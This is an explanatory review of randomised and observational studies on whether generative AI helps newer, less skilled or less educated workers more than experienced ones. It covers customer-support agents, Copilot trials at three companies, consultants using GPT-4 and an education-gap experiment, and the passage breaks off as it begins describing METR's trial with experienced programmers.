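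### Tenure, rank and other workplaces

The agents all did much the same front-line job, and the researchers did not measure their managers' output. The study therefore reports results by tenure and skill but not by rank. Citing it to show that AI helps junior staff more than senior staff treats tenure as seniority.

The study counts tenure only in months when the agent handled chats for their current employer. Someone who joined last month after five years at another call centre would be in the newest group. The result for agents with over a year of tenure is also little evidence about an accountant or an engineer with fifteen years of practice. The assistant may still have helped those longer-tenured agents, because the confidence interval allows a gain of up to 0.14 problems an hour, or about 6% for someone who solves 2.5.

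A second call-centre study suggests that the near-zero result for veterans may not hold elsewhere. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, followed about 150 agents at a European financial company during 2023. Two of its five teams began using a non-generative AI tool that analysed every call and gave the results to the agents' trainers, who had previously picked three calls per agent to review. Time per call fell by 17% for agents with short tenure and by 7% for those with long tenure.

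Newer agents again gained more, but longer-serving agents clearly gained too, mainly by speaking more concisely. The two tools worked very differently, since these agents never saw AI output during a call. The company left its most experienced agents out of the programme, so Fouarge and colleagues cannot say whether the tool would have helped them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that their findings "should not be generalized across all occupations and AI systems". They studied one early assistant in one occupation at one company, where the software and customers' questions were fairly stable. They suggest that when a product changes quickly, an assistant might spread new solutions faster than coworkers could, or keep recommending old ones that no longer work.

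## Why did new agents gain and long-serving agents not?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had the text of the chats, the topic of most of them and a record of how often each support agent followed the assistant's suggestions, so they could test several explanations for who gained. The data best fit the idea that the assistant gave new and less skilled agents know-how they did not yet have. Long-serving agents also followed fewer suggestions at first, but this explains only a small part of their smaller gain. The study does not settle why agents with more than a year of tenure gained almost nothing, because most of the tests compare agents by skill or compare kinds of problem, rather than comparing agents by tenure.

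### Passing on the habits of top performers

Good support agents know when to ask another question, how to calm an angry customer and how to explain a tax form simply. Much of this skill is hard to write down as rules, but a language model can learn it from example chats. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its errors in predicting the text of those chats. The developer therefore made errors on top performers' chats count for more, so the model's suggestions came to resemble what the best agents would write.

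If the assistant passes on these habits, weak agents should gain the most and the best agents very little, because the suggestions only show the best agents their own methods. Every skill group gained except the top fifth, which fits this prediction. The weakest agents also solved a larger share of their chats, which is hard to explain if the assistant only saved them typing.

For a more direct test, Brynjolfsson and colleagues turned the text of each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two texts with the same meaning and 0 for two with nothing in common. For example, a request for help with logging in and a question about why a login has failed score 0.68.

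Before agents had the AI assistant, each agent's chats in one month had a similarity of about 0.67 to the same agent's chats in another month. With the assistant, agents moved away from their earlier writing style, and low-skill agents changed more than top performers. The similarity between the top and bottom fifths of agents was steady at 0.55 without the assistant and rose to 0.61 with it. If 0.67 is roughly the highest similarity to expect, the rise closed about half the gap between the two groups.

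Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this analysis "only suggestive", because what customers ask about also affects the text of a chat. Their method may also make the convergence look larger than it was. They re-sorted agents without the tool into skill groups every month, but kept agents with the tool in the group they were in when they got access. Some agents in the bottom group would have improved anyway, and some in the top group would have slipped, so two fixed groups should become somewhat more alike even if the tool does nothing. Pasting the same stock greeting also makes agents look more alike, even if they haven't adopted each other's way of diagnosing a fault.

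This explanation is about skill, and it accounts for the difference by tenure only if most long-serving agents have already learned the top performers' habits. If it is right, a weak agent with two years' service should gain about as much as an equally weak newcomer, but the study does not compare the two.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

A new agent has also met fewer kinds of problem. To see whether this matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had Gemini sort the chats by topic and estimated how much time the assistant saved on common and rare topics. They measured how often a topic came up across all agents and how often it came up for the individual agent. The estimates using the second measure adjust for how common the topic was overall.

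| Frequency of the topic | Time saved, by frequency across all agents | Time saved, by frequency for the individual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| Fairly common | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| Moderately rare | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| Rarest | 11.8% | 14.2% |

In the middle column, the most common group is payroll, taxes and account access, which make up half of all chats, and the next three groups cover 25%, 15% and 10%. The right-hand column divides topics into four groups according to each agent's own chats. The article's text gives rounder figures of about 10% for common problems, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for very rare ones. It also gives 15% for the problems an individual agent met least often and 10% for those the agent met most often.

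The assistant had the most training examples for common problems, but its suggestions added little there because even a novice probably knows how to reset a customer's password. For moderately rare problems, it still had enough examples to be useful, while many agents had little experience and would otherwise have had to search for the answer. For the rarest problems, it had few examples and sometimes made no suggestion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on how good the tool is compared with the worker, so it may be largest on problems where the tool is not at its best.

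Chance is unlikely to explain why the saving was larger on moderately rare problems than on common ones, but the drop for the rarest problems is less certain. Gemini also made errors when sorting chats by topic. When three people classified 100 chats, at least two agreed on the topic of 75, and Gemini matched the majority in 66% of those. Such errors mix common and rare problems, so the true differences may be larger than those in the table.

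The estimates for individual agents are more useful for explaining why gains differed by tenure. The company did not sort chats before assigning them, so how much an agent had seen of a given topic was partly luck. Among topics equally common overall, the assistant saved more time on those an agent had seen less often. This is good evidence that the assistant makes up for a lack of practice.

Lack of practice may not explain the whole tenure gap. Agents saved 10% of their time even on the topics they handled most often, and that figure should be close to zero if the tool helped only with unfamiliar problems. But the measure ranks topics by how often they come up in each agent's own chats. Payroll could be the most common topic both for a newcomer who has handled it ten times and for a veteran who has handled it a thousand times, so the table probably understates the effect of practice.

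Lack of practice can explain why agents in their first month gained about twice as much as anyone else, but it does not easily explain the pattern at longer tenures. People gain practice gradually, so the benefit of the assistant should shrink gradually too. Instead, the gain hardly changed between one month and twelve months of tenure and then almost vanished.

### How much does lower use explain?

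Long-serving agents may have gained less because they ignored the assistant. The developer counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of individual agents' monthly rates fell between 23% and 50%. Ignoring most suggestions may have been sensible, since some were wrong or irrelevant. Programmers accepted a similar share of GitHub Copilot's suggestions, 27% to 46%, according to GitHub figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite.

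Agents who followed more of the tool's suggestions gained more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided agents into fifths by the share of suggestions they followed in their first month with the tool. The lowest fifth went on to solve 0.21 more problems an hour and the highest 0.43 more, or about 11% and 22% of average output before access. In that first month, agents with more than a year of tenure followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months.

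By a rough calculation, this difference of seven percentage points in adherence explains perhaps a seventh of the gap in gains between veterans and agents with one to two months of tenure, and less of the gap between veterans and agents in their first month. Adherence was below 20% in the least adherent third of agents and just above 50% in the most adherent third, a difference of at least 30 points. The lowest and highest fifths of agents by adherence are even further apart, and their gains differ by 0.22 problems an hour. If the gain rises evenly with adherence, seven points account for at most about 0.05 problems an hour. Veterans gained 0.36 fewer problems an hour than agents with one to two months of tenure, and 0.68 fewer than those in their first month.

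Even the agents who followed the fewest suggestions solved 0.21 more problems an hour with the tool, while veterans solved only 0.03 more. Seldom following the suggestions therefore does not fully explain why veterans gained so little.

Strong and weak agents followed a similar share of the AI's suggestions from the start, so lower use by strong agents explains almost none of the gap in gains. With the suggestions, the weakest fifth of agents solved 0.53 more problems an hour, while the strongest fifth gained almost nothing.

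These comparisons do not prove that following suggestions causes the gain. Agents may follow the tool more because they find it useful, in which case the calculation overstates what veterans lost by using it less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adherence rose by more than half within five months among the agents who had started out following the fewest suggestions, whereas it should have stayed low if they had no use for the tool. Veterans' adherence rose faster than newcomers', and the tenure groups were about level after five months. The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same agents over time, so sceptics leaving does not fully explain it.

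Rising adherence to the AI's suggestions is weaker evidence of their usefulness than it looks. Adherence rose as quickly among the strongest agents as among everyone else, although the strongest agents gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly. Accepting a suggestion takes less effort than composing a reply, so agents may do it more often even when it does not improve their work. If veterans gained little mainly because they used the suggestions less, their output should have risen as their adherence caught up. The study does not report their gains month by month, so readers cannot check whether it did.

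### Why the best agents' work got slightly worse

An agent who has nothing to learn from the tool should see no change, so the small declines in quality among the top fifth of agents and among veterans need another explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the recommendations may distract strong agents, or lead them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

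The top fifth of agents handled slightly more chats an hour, but their chats did not get shorter, so they must have been running more at once. This suggests divided attention more than shortcuts, which should have made their chats shorter. Shortcuts are more plausible for veterans, who finished chats a little sooner.

Regression to the mean may account for part of the decline in the top fifth, but not for the decline among veterans.

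*Generative AI in Action* describes Alibaba's trial, in January and February 2024, of a tool that suggested a diagnosis and a solution near the start of each chat. Among the fifth of agents with the highest earlier ratings, access to the tool lowered the average customer rating by an estimated 0.28 points on a five-point scale. It also raised the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days by 0.9 percentage points. The fall in ratings may again be partly regression to the mean, but this is a less likely explanation for the rise in repeat contacts.

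The tool appears to have led these agents to switch between chats more. Using it raised the time they spent away from each chat by an estimated 27% and the time customers waited for replies by 9%. The delays came later in the chat, after agents had finished using the tool. Half of the agents' switches were to another chat in which they were still identifying the problem. The share of customers who returned within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, but later returns did not reliably change. This is the pattern one would expect if agents were leaving conversations unfinished.

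These estimates compare using the tool in every chat with never using it. The top fifth used it in 18% of chats, so the actual changes were about a fifth as large. The increase in time away is statistically weak, and *Generative AI in Action* describes the evidence only as consistent with disrupted work.

There was less sign that strong agents relied too much on the tool. They used it in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated fifth, and they spent no longer deciding whether to accept a suggestion. They used it in 19.7% of chats when its diagnosis matched the category they later recorded for the problem, and in 15.5% when it did not. The difference was similar for weak agents. Strong agents were therefore no more careless than their colleagues, although agents at every level often used suggestions with a mismatched diagnosis.

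The results of both studies are easier to explain by divided attention than by strong agents blindly accepting poor answers. But chats in the Alibaba trial averaged less than eight minutes, compared with about 40 minutes in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and none of the Alibaba agents had a year of tenure. The trial helps explain losses among strong newcomers, but it cannot show why quality fell among veterans.

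### Who supplies the next examples?

The small decline among top agents could do more harm in the long run than it does to their own customers. The assistant learned largely from their chats, so when one of them works out how to fix a new software fault, the solution can later reach every agent who uses the tool. If top agents accept its suggestions more often and work out fewer solutions themselves, the next version will have less to learn from and will train partly on text that the previous version wrote.

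Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this during their study. The developer updated the model with new data up to once a month, and early and late joiners had similar gains in their first month, which suggests that newer versions were no worse. This is only mildly reassuring, because most agents received the tool within a few months of one another, probably too soon for the tool's own suggestions to make up much of the training data. The company's software was also fairly stable, so old solutions mostly still worked.

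*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to describe how the problem could develop over a longer period. In it, facts change from time to time, and people can either find out the current answer, which takes effort, or ask an AI model. Their writing then becomes training data for the next AI model. At first, asking is easy and accurate, so more people do it. The training data then fill up with copied answers, some out of date, and accuracy falls until asking is no better than finding out.

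If a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it out costs c, a person who does so gains 1 − c. When asking costs nothing, people stop switching between the two once the AI model's accuracy, a*, satisfies:

a* = 1 − c

With c = 0.3, for example, accuracy settles at 70%. People end up no better off than they were before the AI model existed, a result known as Rogers' paradox. This happens because nobody is rewarded for the benefit their fresh answers bring to others.

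A company is better placed than the people in this model because it can notice the problem and pay for new answers. The outcome labels on the support assistant's training chats should also help remove solutions that no longer work, but they cannot supply a solution no agent has found. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility of paying workers for their contributions to training. An agent's value to the company would then include the examples she produces as well as the problems she solves. Bonuses based only on speed and resolutions give her no reason to spend an extra ten minutes on an answer that would mainly help others.

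Workers may also hesitate to teach a system that could replace them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that experts produce the data needed to automate their work by handling difficult cases. As a group, they would do better to withhold the data, but each gains by selling it while it is still valuable, and they have no way to coordinate. This argument is theoretical, and the customer-support study offers no evidence that agents held anything back.

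In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), knowledge workers said they would be less willing to let their organisation's AI systems reuse their expertise than to let human professionals do so, although about 77% would still agree to reuse by AI. They expected credit for their contributions, and the right to correct or withdraw them, to make more difference when the recipient was an AI system. Some call centres have already made this kind of contribution part of the job. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that highly skilled agents were reviewing the AI's suggestions and writing better ones.

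## Does the pattern appear when access is randomised?

In most of the randomised trials covered here, less skilled or less experienced participants gained more from generative AI. The evidence is much stronger for skill than for tenure. The main workplace trials tested GitHub Copilot at three companies and found larger gains for newer and more junior developers, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. Experiments with short set tasks give clearer results but hardly test tenure.

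### Three company trials of Copilot

The companies ran these trials in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was still a suggestion tool, to decide whether to adopt it and how widely. Cui and colleagues analysed the data afterwards.

Microsoft began its trial in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It chose about half of 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States, and told them by email that they could sign up for Copilot. Only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but by April so many developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot that Microsoft ended the trial early. Copilot use therefore differed substantially between the two groups for only a few weeks.

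Accenture's trial started in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. The company emailed developers, offered training and asked managers to encourage their teams to use the tool. Uptake levelled off at just over 60% within two months. The third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, invited all 3,054 of its developers in random order over several weeks in September and October 2023. Some teams got access six weeks before others, which left little time to compare them.

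Because many developers ignored the offer, Cui and colleagues estimated the effect of using Copilot by scaling up the effect of being offered it. They gave more weight to weeks when the two groups' use of the tool differed most. The table shows the results for pull requests. A standard error measures the likely size of random error in an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

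| Company | Developers analysed | Effect of using Copilot on pull requests | Standard error | Weight in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| All three | 4,867 | +26.1% | 10.3 | 100% |

The last column weights each company in proportion to 1 divided by its standard error squared, so more precise estimates count for more. The manufacturer had 62% of the developers, but its estimate gets only 6% of the weight. The widely quoted figure of 26% mostly reflects the result at Microsoft, the only one of the three companies where the effect on pull requests was statistically significant on its own.

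A fourth trial began at Accenture in April 2023, but the company abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Records of who used Copilot were incomplete, but a rough estimate for the remaining 204 developers is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain to 21%, which is still statistically significant.

The estimates are imprecise because developers' output varies widely. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in 63% of their recorded weeks, while the highest count for one developer in one week was 892. At Accenture, developers completed none in 87% of their weeks.

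Evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%.

### Did newer and more junior developers gain more?

Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels. Cui and colleagues divided its developers in half by tenure and again by level, then estimated how using Copilot affected pull requests, commits and builds (attempts to turn code into a working program). The p-value is the probability of finding a difference between groups at least as large as the one observed if the true effects were the same in both. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

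| Measure | Short tenure | Long tenure | p-value of the difference | Junior level | Senior level | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +39% | +13% | 0.21 | +40% | +7% | 0.13 |
| Commits | +27% | +8% | 0.28 | +21% | +16% | 0.77 |
| Builds | +35% | +9% | 0.26 | +29% | +13% | 0.47 |

Output rose by 27% to 39% for developers with short tenure and by 8% to 13% for those with long tenure. It rose by 21% to 40% for juniors and by 7% to 16% for seniors. Short-tenure and junior developers gained more in every row, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The three rows are also not independent evidence, because they describe the same people in the same weeks, and a developer who submits more pull requests will usually make more commits too.

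A rough calculation from the p-values gives a 95% interval for the difference in pull-request gains of about −15 to +67 percentage points by tenure, and about −10 to +76 by level. Newer developers may have gained far more than longer-serving ones, or slightly less. If the true difference by tenure is 26 points, a trial would need roughly five times as many developers as Microsoft's to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

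Cui and colleagues may understate the gains of long-serving developers. They counted people as users from the first time they tried Copilot, even if they later gave it up, and long-serving developers gave it up more often. This cannot explain the gap between juniors and seniors, who kept using the tool at similar rates. Acceptance rates for suggestions differed very little. Developers with short tenure accepted 25.4% and those with long tenure 24.3%, a smaller gap than Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among support agents in their first month with the assistant.

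An appendix to the article reports a second set of results that at first looks much stronger. It compares all the developers Microsoft offered Copilot with those it didn't, regardless of who used it, over the first 29 weeks. The offer raised pull requests by 15% for developers with short tenure and lowered them by 5% for those with long tenure. It raised them by 13% for juniors and lowered them by 8% for seniors. The differences by tenure and by level are both highly statistically significant.

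Differences in uptake alone cannot produce a gap of 20 points, though Cui and colleagues caution that the groups may have taken up or used Copilot to different extents. On average, the offer raised the share of developers using Copilot over these weeks by about 18 percentage points, and using it raised pull requests by an estimated 22%. Even if that whole rise in use had come from the newer half of developers, and each added user had gained 22%, the gap would be about 8 points.

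The negative figures are odd as well, because an email that most people ignored should not have reduced anyone's output. One possible cause is that new developers produce more code as they settle in, while senior ones may move towards management. The regression adjusts for each developer's usual output and for each week, but Cui and colleagues mention no separate time trend for each group. Without one, part of the newcomers' ordinary improvement would appear as a benefit of Copilot, and part of the senior developers' ordinary decline as harm. The same problem could affect the estimates in the table above, in which case the true differences are smaller.

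### Why "significant for juniors but not for seniors" is not a difference

In the introduction to a February 2025 draft, Cui and colleagues wrote that Copilot significantly raised output for recent hires and juniors "but not" for longer-serving and more senior developers. This does not show that the two groups responded differently, though many readers would conclude that it does. The mistake is common in research on who gains from AI.

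Suppose a trial finds that juniors gain 30% and seniors 20%, each with a standard error of 14. The juniors' gain is 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is significant. The seniors' gain is 1.4 standard errors from zero, which is not. To find out whether the groups differ, a researcher must test the difference itself:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

b₁ and b₂ are the two gains, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors, for groups that do not overlap. The difference is less precise than either gain because it contains the random error of both. Here the difference is 10 points and its standard error is √(14² + 14²) ≈ 20, so z is about 0.5. A gap that size would often arise by chance even if the two groups' true gains were identical.

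The opposite mistake is to read an insignificant difference as proof that everyone gained equally. The Microsoft intervals are far too wide for that.

Cui and colleagues dropped the sentence from the introduction in their June 2025 revision. *Management Science* has since published the article with the same combined estimate of 26%. In the published abstract, they add that results vary across the experiments, but they still state without qualification that less experienced developers had "greater productivity gains".

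Popular accounts have simplified the result further. In *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, an article for MIT's business school, Walsh writes that recent hires and juniors raised their output by 27% to 39%, compared with 8% to 13% for "more senior developers". These are the figures for tenure, and Walsh has relabelled the longer-serving group as senior. Walsh also quotes Demirer, one of the researchers, as saying that for more experienced developers "we actually don't see much of an effect". Yet these developers' pull requests rose by an estimated 13%, nearly as much as the 15% gain in the customer-support study, though the 13% estimate is much less certain.

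Because the companies designed the trials for their own purposes, nobody registered an analysis plan in advance, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. Registration matters most for comparisons between subgroups, because a researcher who can choose among several ways of dividing people and several measures of output will usually find an interesting gap.

### Customer support again, with random assignment

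The Alibaba trial described in *Generative AI in Action* is the closest randomised counterpart to the customer-support study. Agents in the trial handled returns, refunds, repairs and delivery problems for shoppers on Taobao, an online marketplace, and the assistant ran on Alibaba's Qwen language models.

On average, agents with access finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but customers were as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. As in the customer-support study, agents worked faster without reliably solving a larger share of problems, and the less skilled sped up the most. The trial therefore supports that study's finding about skill, in the same occupation. It offers little evidence about long-serving staff, because it compares agents by their earlier ratings and the agents were relatively junior as a group.

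### Early experiments with writing and code

Most randomised evidence comes from experiments in which everyone does the same tasks, so the results can be compared directly. In an early and influential example, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals, some of whom could use ChatGPT. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), access raised writing quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83. People who had written worse without ChatGPT gained more.

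Peng and colleagues ran their web-server experiment in May and June 2022 with 95 freelance programmers. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, but the confidence interval for the reduction in time ran from 21% to 89%. Access to Copilot was randomised, but the averages cover only the 70 people who finished, so the comparison is not fully random.

The experiment by Peng and colleagues is often cited as evidence that novices gain more, but it supports this only weakly. Each additional year of programming experience reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, with a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Peng and colleagues tested eight characteristics on a very small sample, and others gave clearer results. Programmers aged 25 to 44 gained more than the rest, as did those who spent more hours a day coding.

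### Consultants using GPT-4

A larger experiment tested AI on work it did well and on work it did badly. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The data are from 2023, when the paper first circulated, and the AI was the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April that year.

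Every consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave a measure of skill. Researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training package on how to write prompts. The consultants had an incentive to do well because the top 20% of performers had their results reported to their supervisors, which could affect bonuses and promotion.

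About half the consultants, 385 people, had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. They answered up to 18 questions, which involved work such as brainstorming ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do such work well. Business students, who weren't told which consultants had used AI, graded the answers from 1 to 10. Design students with footwear experience later regraded them, with similar results.

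The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training, a gain of 30% to 34%. Consultants with AI also completed about 12% more of the questions and worked about 25% faster. Some summaries, including the one by Cruces and colleagues, report a gain in quality of more than 40%, but that figure is not in the published article.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete and suggested one brand, but details in the interview notes showed that another was correct. GPT-4 tended to miss those details if a consultant just pasted in the material.

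| Group | Correct answer on the brand task | Average time | Score for coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The share of correct answers was 84% without AI and 65% across both AI groups, a drop of 19 percentage points, or about 23% in relative terms. The abstract therefore understates the loss when it describes AI users as "19% less likely" to be right. The trained group did worse than the untrained one, although the difference was only weakly significant (p ≈ 0.08). Perhaps the training made people trust the tool more.

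The graders who scored coherence did not know which answer was correct. They gave higher marks to consultants with AI even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who judges a report by how well it argues would therefore have trouble spotting these errors.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Their second experiment covers only one task that AI did badly, so it shows how much harm over-reliance can do but not how often such tasks come up at work. The boundary also moves with each new model, and current models may well be able to do the brand task.

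### Did weaker consultants gain more?

A chart in the published article shows that, on the shoe task, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first exercise improved more than those in the top half. Cruces and colleagues put the improvements at about 43% for the bottom half and 17% for the top half, figures that are among the most quoted in the field.

The separate results for weaker and stronger consultants are less secure than the average effect. The chart follows only the consultants with AI and compares their scores on the first exercise with their scores on the shoe task. It does not compare weak consultants with AI to weak consultants without it, so this part of the analysis makes no use of the random assignment. Regression to the mean is a serious problem because the researchers sorted people by the same scores they used as the starting point.

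The article also reports that, across all 385 consultants, one extra point on the first exercise went with only 0.17 extra points on the shoe task. AI probably weakened that link by raising weak consultants' scores towards those of strong ones. But even if it removed the link entirely for the two-thirds of consultants who had AI, the link among the rest would have to be about 0.5 to produce the overall figure. On this rough calculation, at least half of the gap between strong and weak consultants on the first exercise would have disappeared on the shoe task without any AI.

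Weaker consultants probably gained somewhat more, since the top half also had less room to improve on GPT-4's answers, but the true difference is likely smaller than 43% against 17%. The top half still gained substantially, unlike the most skilled support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

The article does not report whether weaker or stronger consultants lost more on the brand task, and it does not estimate the effect of AI by tenure on either task. All the participants were early in their consulting careers, and about half had been with the firm for a year or less. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the results may differ for more experienced managers.

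### The gap between education levels

Consultants at one elite firm resemble one another far more than workers in general do. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, with a wide range of schooling, and ran their experiment online between September and November 2025. The higher-education group had completed more than half of a university or other post-school course. Everyone else had finished secondary school but completed less than half of such a course, or none of it.

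Participants read an email from a fictional boss, studied several sources of information about a business problem, and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Good answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards. To keep the contest fair, the researchers ranked people only against others with the same education level and AI access.

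| | Gain from access to AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Lower education | 1.24 |
| Higher education | 0.83 |

Without AI, the higher-education group scored 0.55 standard deviations above the other group. With AI, the lead was 0.14, about a quarter as large. Each education group had members with and without AI, so this comparison uses the random assignment properly, unlike the split in the consultants' experiment. Regression to the mean is not a concern, because the researchers did not group people by an earlier score.

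The result is good evidence that AI narrowed the performance gap between people with different schooling on one task. But education is not the same as tenure, seniority or skill, and whether there is a gap to narrow depends on the task. Cruces and colleagues mention unpublished British research by Haslberger and colleagues in which, when working without AI, people with more education did no better than those with less.

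To check whether participants had merely handed the work to the assistant, Cruces and colleagues removed the assistant as soon as people submitted their replies. They then asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem and recall some of the details.

Participants who had used AI did no worse on these questions than those who had worked alone. In the lower-education group, they did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, but still scored 0.20 below the higher-education participants who had used AI, so a little of the gap had returned. The questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same case, so the results show that people had taken in the material but not whether they could solve a new problem unaided.

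Records of the conversations help explain both results. People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies even if they put little time and effort into the task. On the later questions, heavy users did much better only if they had also worked hard at the task. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these comparisons are not randomised, and those who made an effort may have been better at such problems anyway. More educated participants gave more detailed instructions and organised their work with the tool somewhat better, which may be why a small gap remained.

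### Experience in negotiation and skill with AI

*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) reports an experiment on preparing for a negotiation. Participants either read a case without help or used one of three AI tools (an open-ended chatbot and two more structured ones). All three tools led to better preparation. Among people without AI, those who had negotiated more prepared better, but experience had no detectable effect among people who used AI.

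This fits the idea that AI makes up for missing experience, but it has the same weakness as the early account of the Copilot trials. A link that is significant in one group and undetectable in the others does not by itself show that the link differs between them. The analysis was also exploratory, and because the researchers did not specifically recruit professional negotiators, it provides little evidence about people who negotiate for a living.

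Other randomised evidence suggests that schooling and subject knowledge do not always predict who benefits. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked people comparable to early-career workers to teach themselves a technical subject, using either a language model or traditional materials. Average performance was higher with the model, but the gains depended on how well people could get useful answers from it, filter them and check them, rather than on their grades or prior knowledge. People who did this poorly gained little, and some did worse than they would have with traditional materials.

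The experiment randomised access to the model but not skill at using it, which may correlate with persistence or general intelligence. Giving some participants diagrams of how the main concepts fitted together made results less uneven. This suggests that part of the difference comes from how people organise the work, and that an employer could reduce it.

### What random assignment adds

The Copilot trials show how much the method can matter, because Cui and colleagues also analysed the data without using the random assignment. They compared developers who had started using Copilot with those who had not yet started, much as a difference-in-differences study of an ordinary rollout would.

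| Company | Effect on pull requests, using random assignment | Effect on pull requests, comparing users with non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27.4% | +7.6% |
| Accenture | +17.9% | +52.7% |
| Manufacturer | +54.0% | +1.7% |

Which method gives the higher estimate varies by company, so no simple correction would reconcile them. Some of the difference is random error, since the estimates in the middle column are very imprecise, and the two methods also measure gains for slightly different groups of people. But the simpler comparison has a clear weakness, because developers chose when to start using Copilot and might well have started just as a busy project began.

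The customer-support study is less exposed to this problem, because managers and the limited number of training places largely determined when support agents got the assistant. Its estimate is also far more precise. Random assignment removes one source of error, but programmers' output varies so much that a small or short trial can still be further from the truth than a careful study without randomisation.

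A trial of Copilot cannot show that rank itself is the reason gains differ, because employers don't assign rank or tenure at random. Juniors are also younger on average, more willing to try new tools and probably working on different code. Results also differ between trials. In METR's trial, which also assigned AI at random, AI slowed experienced open-source programmers down.

### What short set tasks leave out

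Cruces and colleagues deliberately chose a problem that required no knowledge of a particular company or subject, so that no participant had an unfair advantage. This makes sense for studying education, but the task doesn't test most of what people learn by staying in a job, such as how the firm's products fail and which colleague to ask.

In the consultants' experiment, people who had been at the firm for a year or less scored about the same on the shoe task as their longer-serving colleagues, after adjusting for AI access and other characteristics. There was therefore little or no tenure advantage for AI to erase. On the brand task, newer consultants were 12 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. Experience evidently helped there, but this figure combines people with and without AI, so it cannot show whether AI narrowed or widened the gap.

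Set tasks also take away the decision about whether to use AI. Of the consultants with access, 97.6% used it at least once during the experiment, whereas at Microsoft fewer than half of the developers offered Copilot had taken it up after 29 weeks. In ordinary work, people can leave the tool alone when they expect it to be useless, which should protect them from some of the kind of errors seen on the brand task, but they can also ignore it when it would have helped.

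Dell'Acqua and colleagues also warn that results may differ where employers pay for speed, as many call centres do. Boston Consulting Group rewards good work delivered by the deadline, regardless of the hours spent on it. A support agent with a bonus for short chats has more reason to accept an adequate suggestion than a consultant whose supervisor will read the report.

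## Did AI slow down experienced programmers, and does it still?

In a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, Becker and colleagues found that highly experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. A second trial later that year suggested that AI made programmers faster, but by then so many disliked working without AI that METR considers its own figures unreliable.

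### The early-2025 trial

The 16 programmers contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each had made about 1,500 commits to their project over an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The average task took two hours.

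On tasks where METR allowed AI, programmers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a chatbot and an AI agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They usually ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, two of Anthropic's AI models.

Programmers reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Before the random assignment, they had also forecast how long it would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues used the forecast without AI to adjust for difficulty:

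log Tᵢ = α + βAIᵢ + δ log Fᵢ + εᵢ

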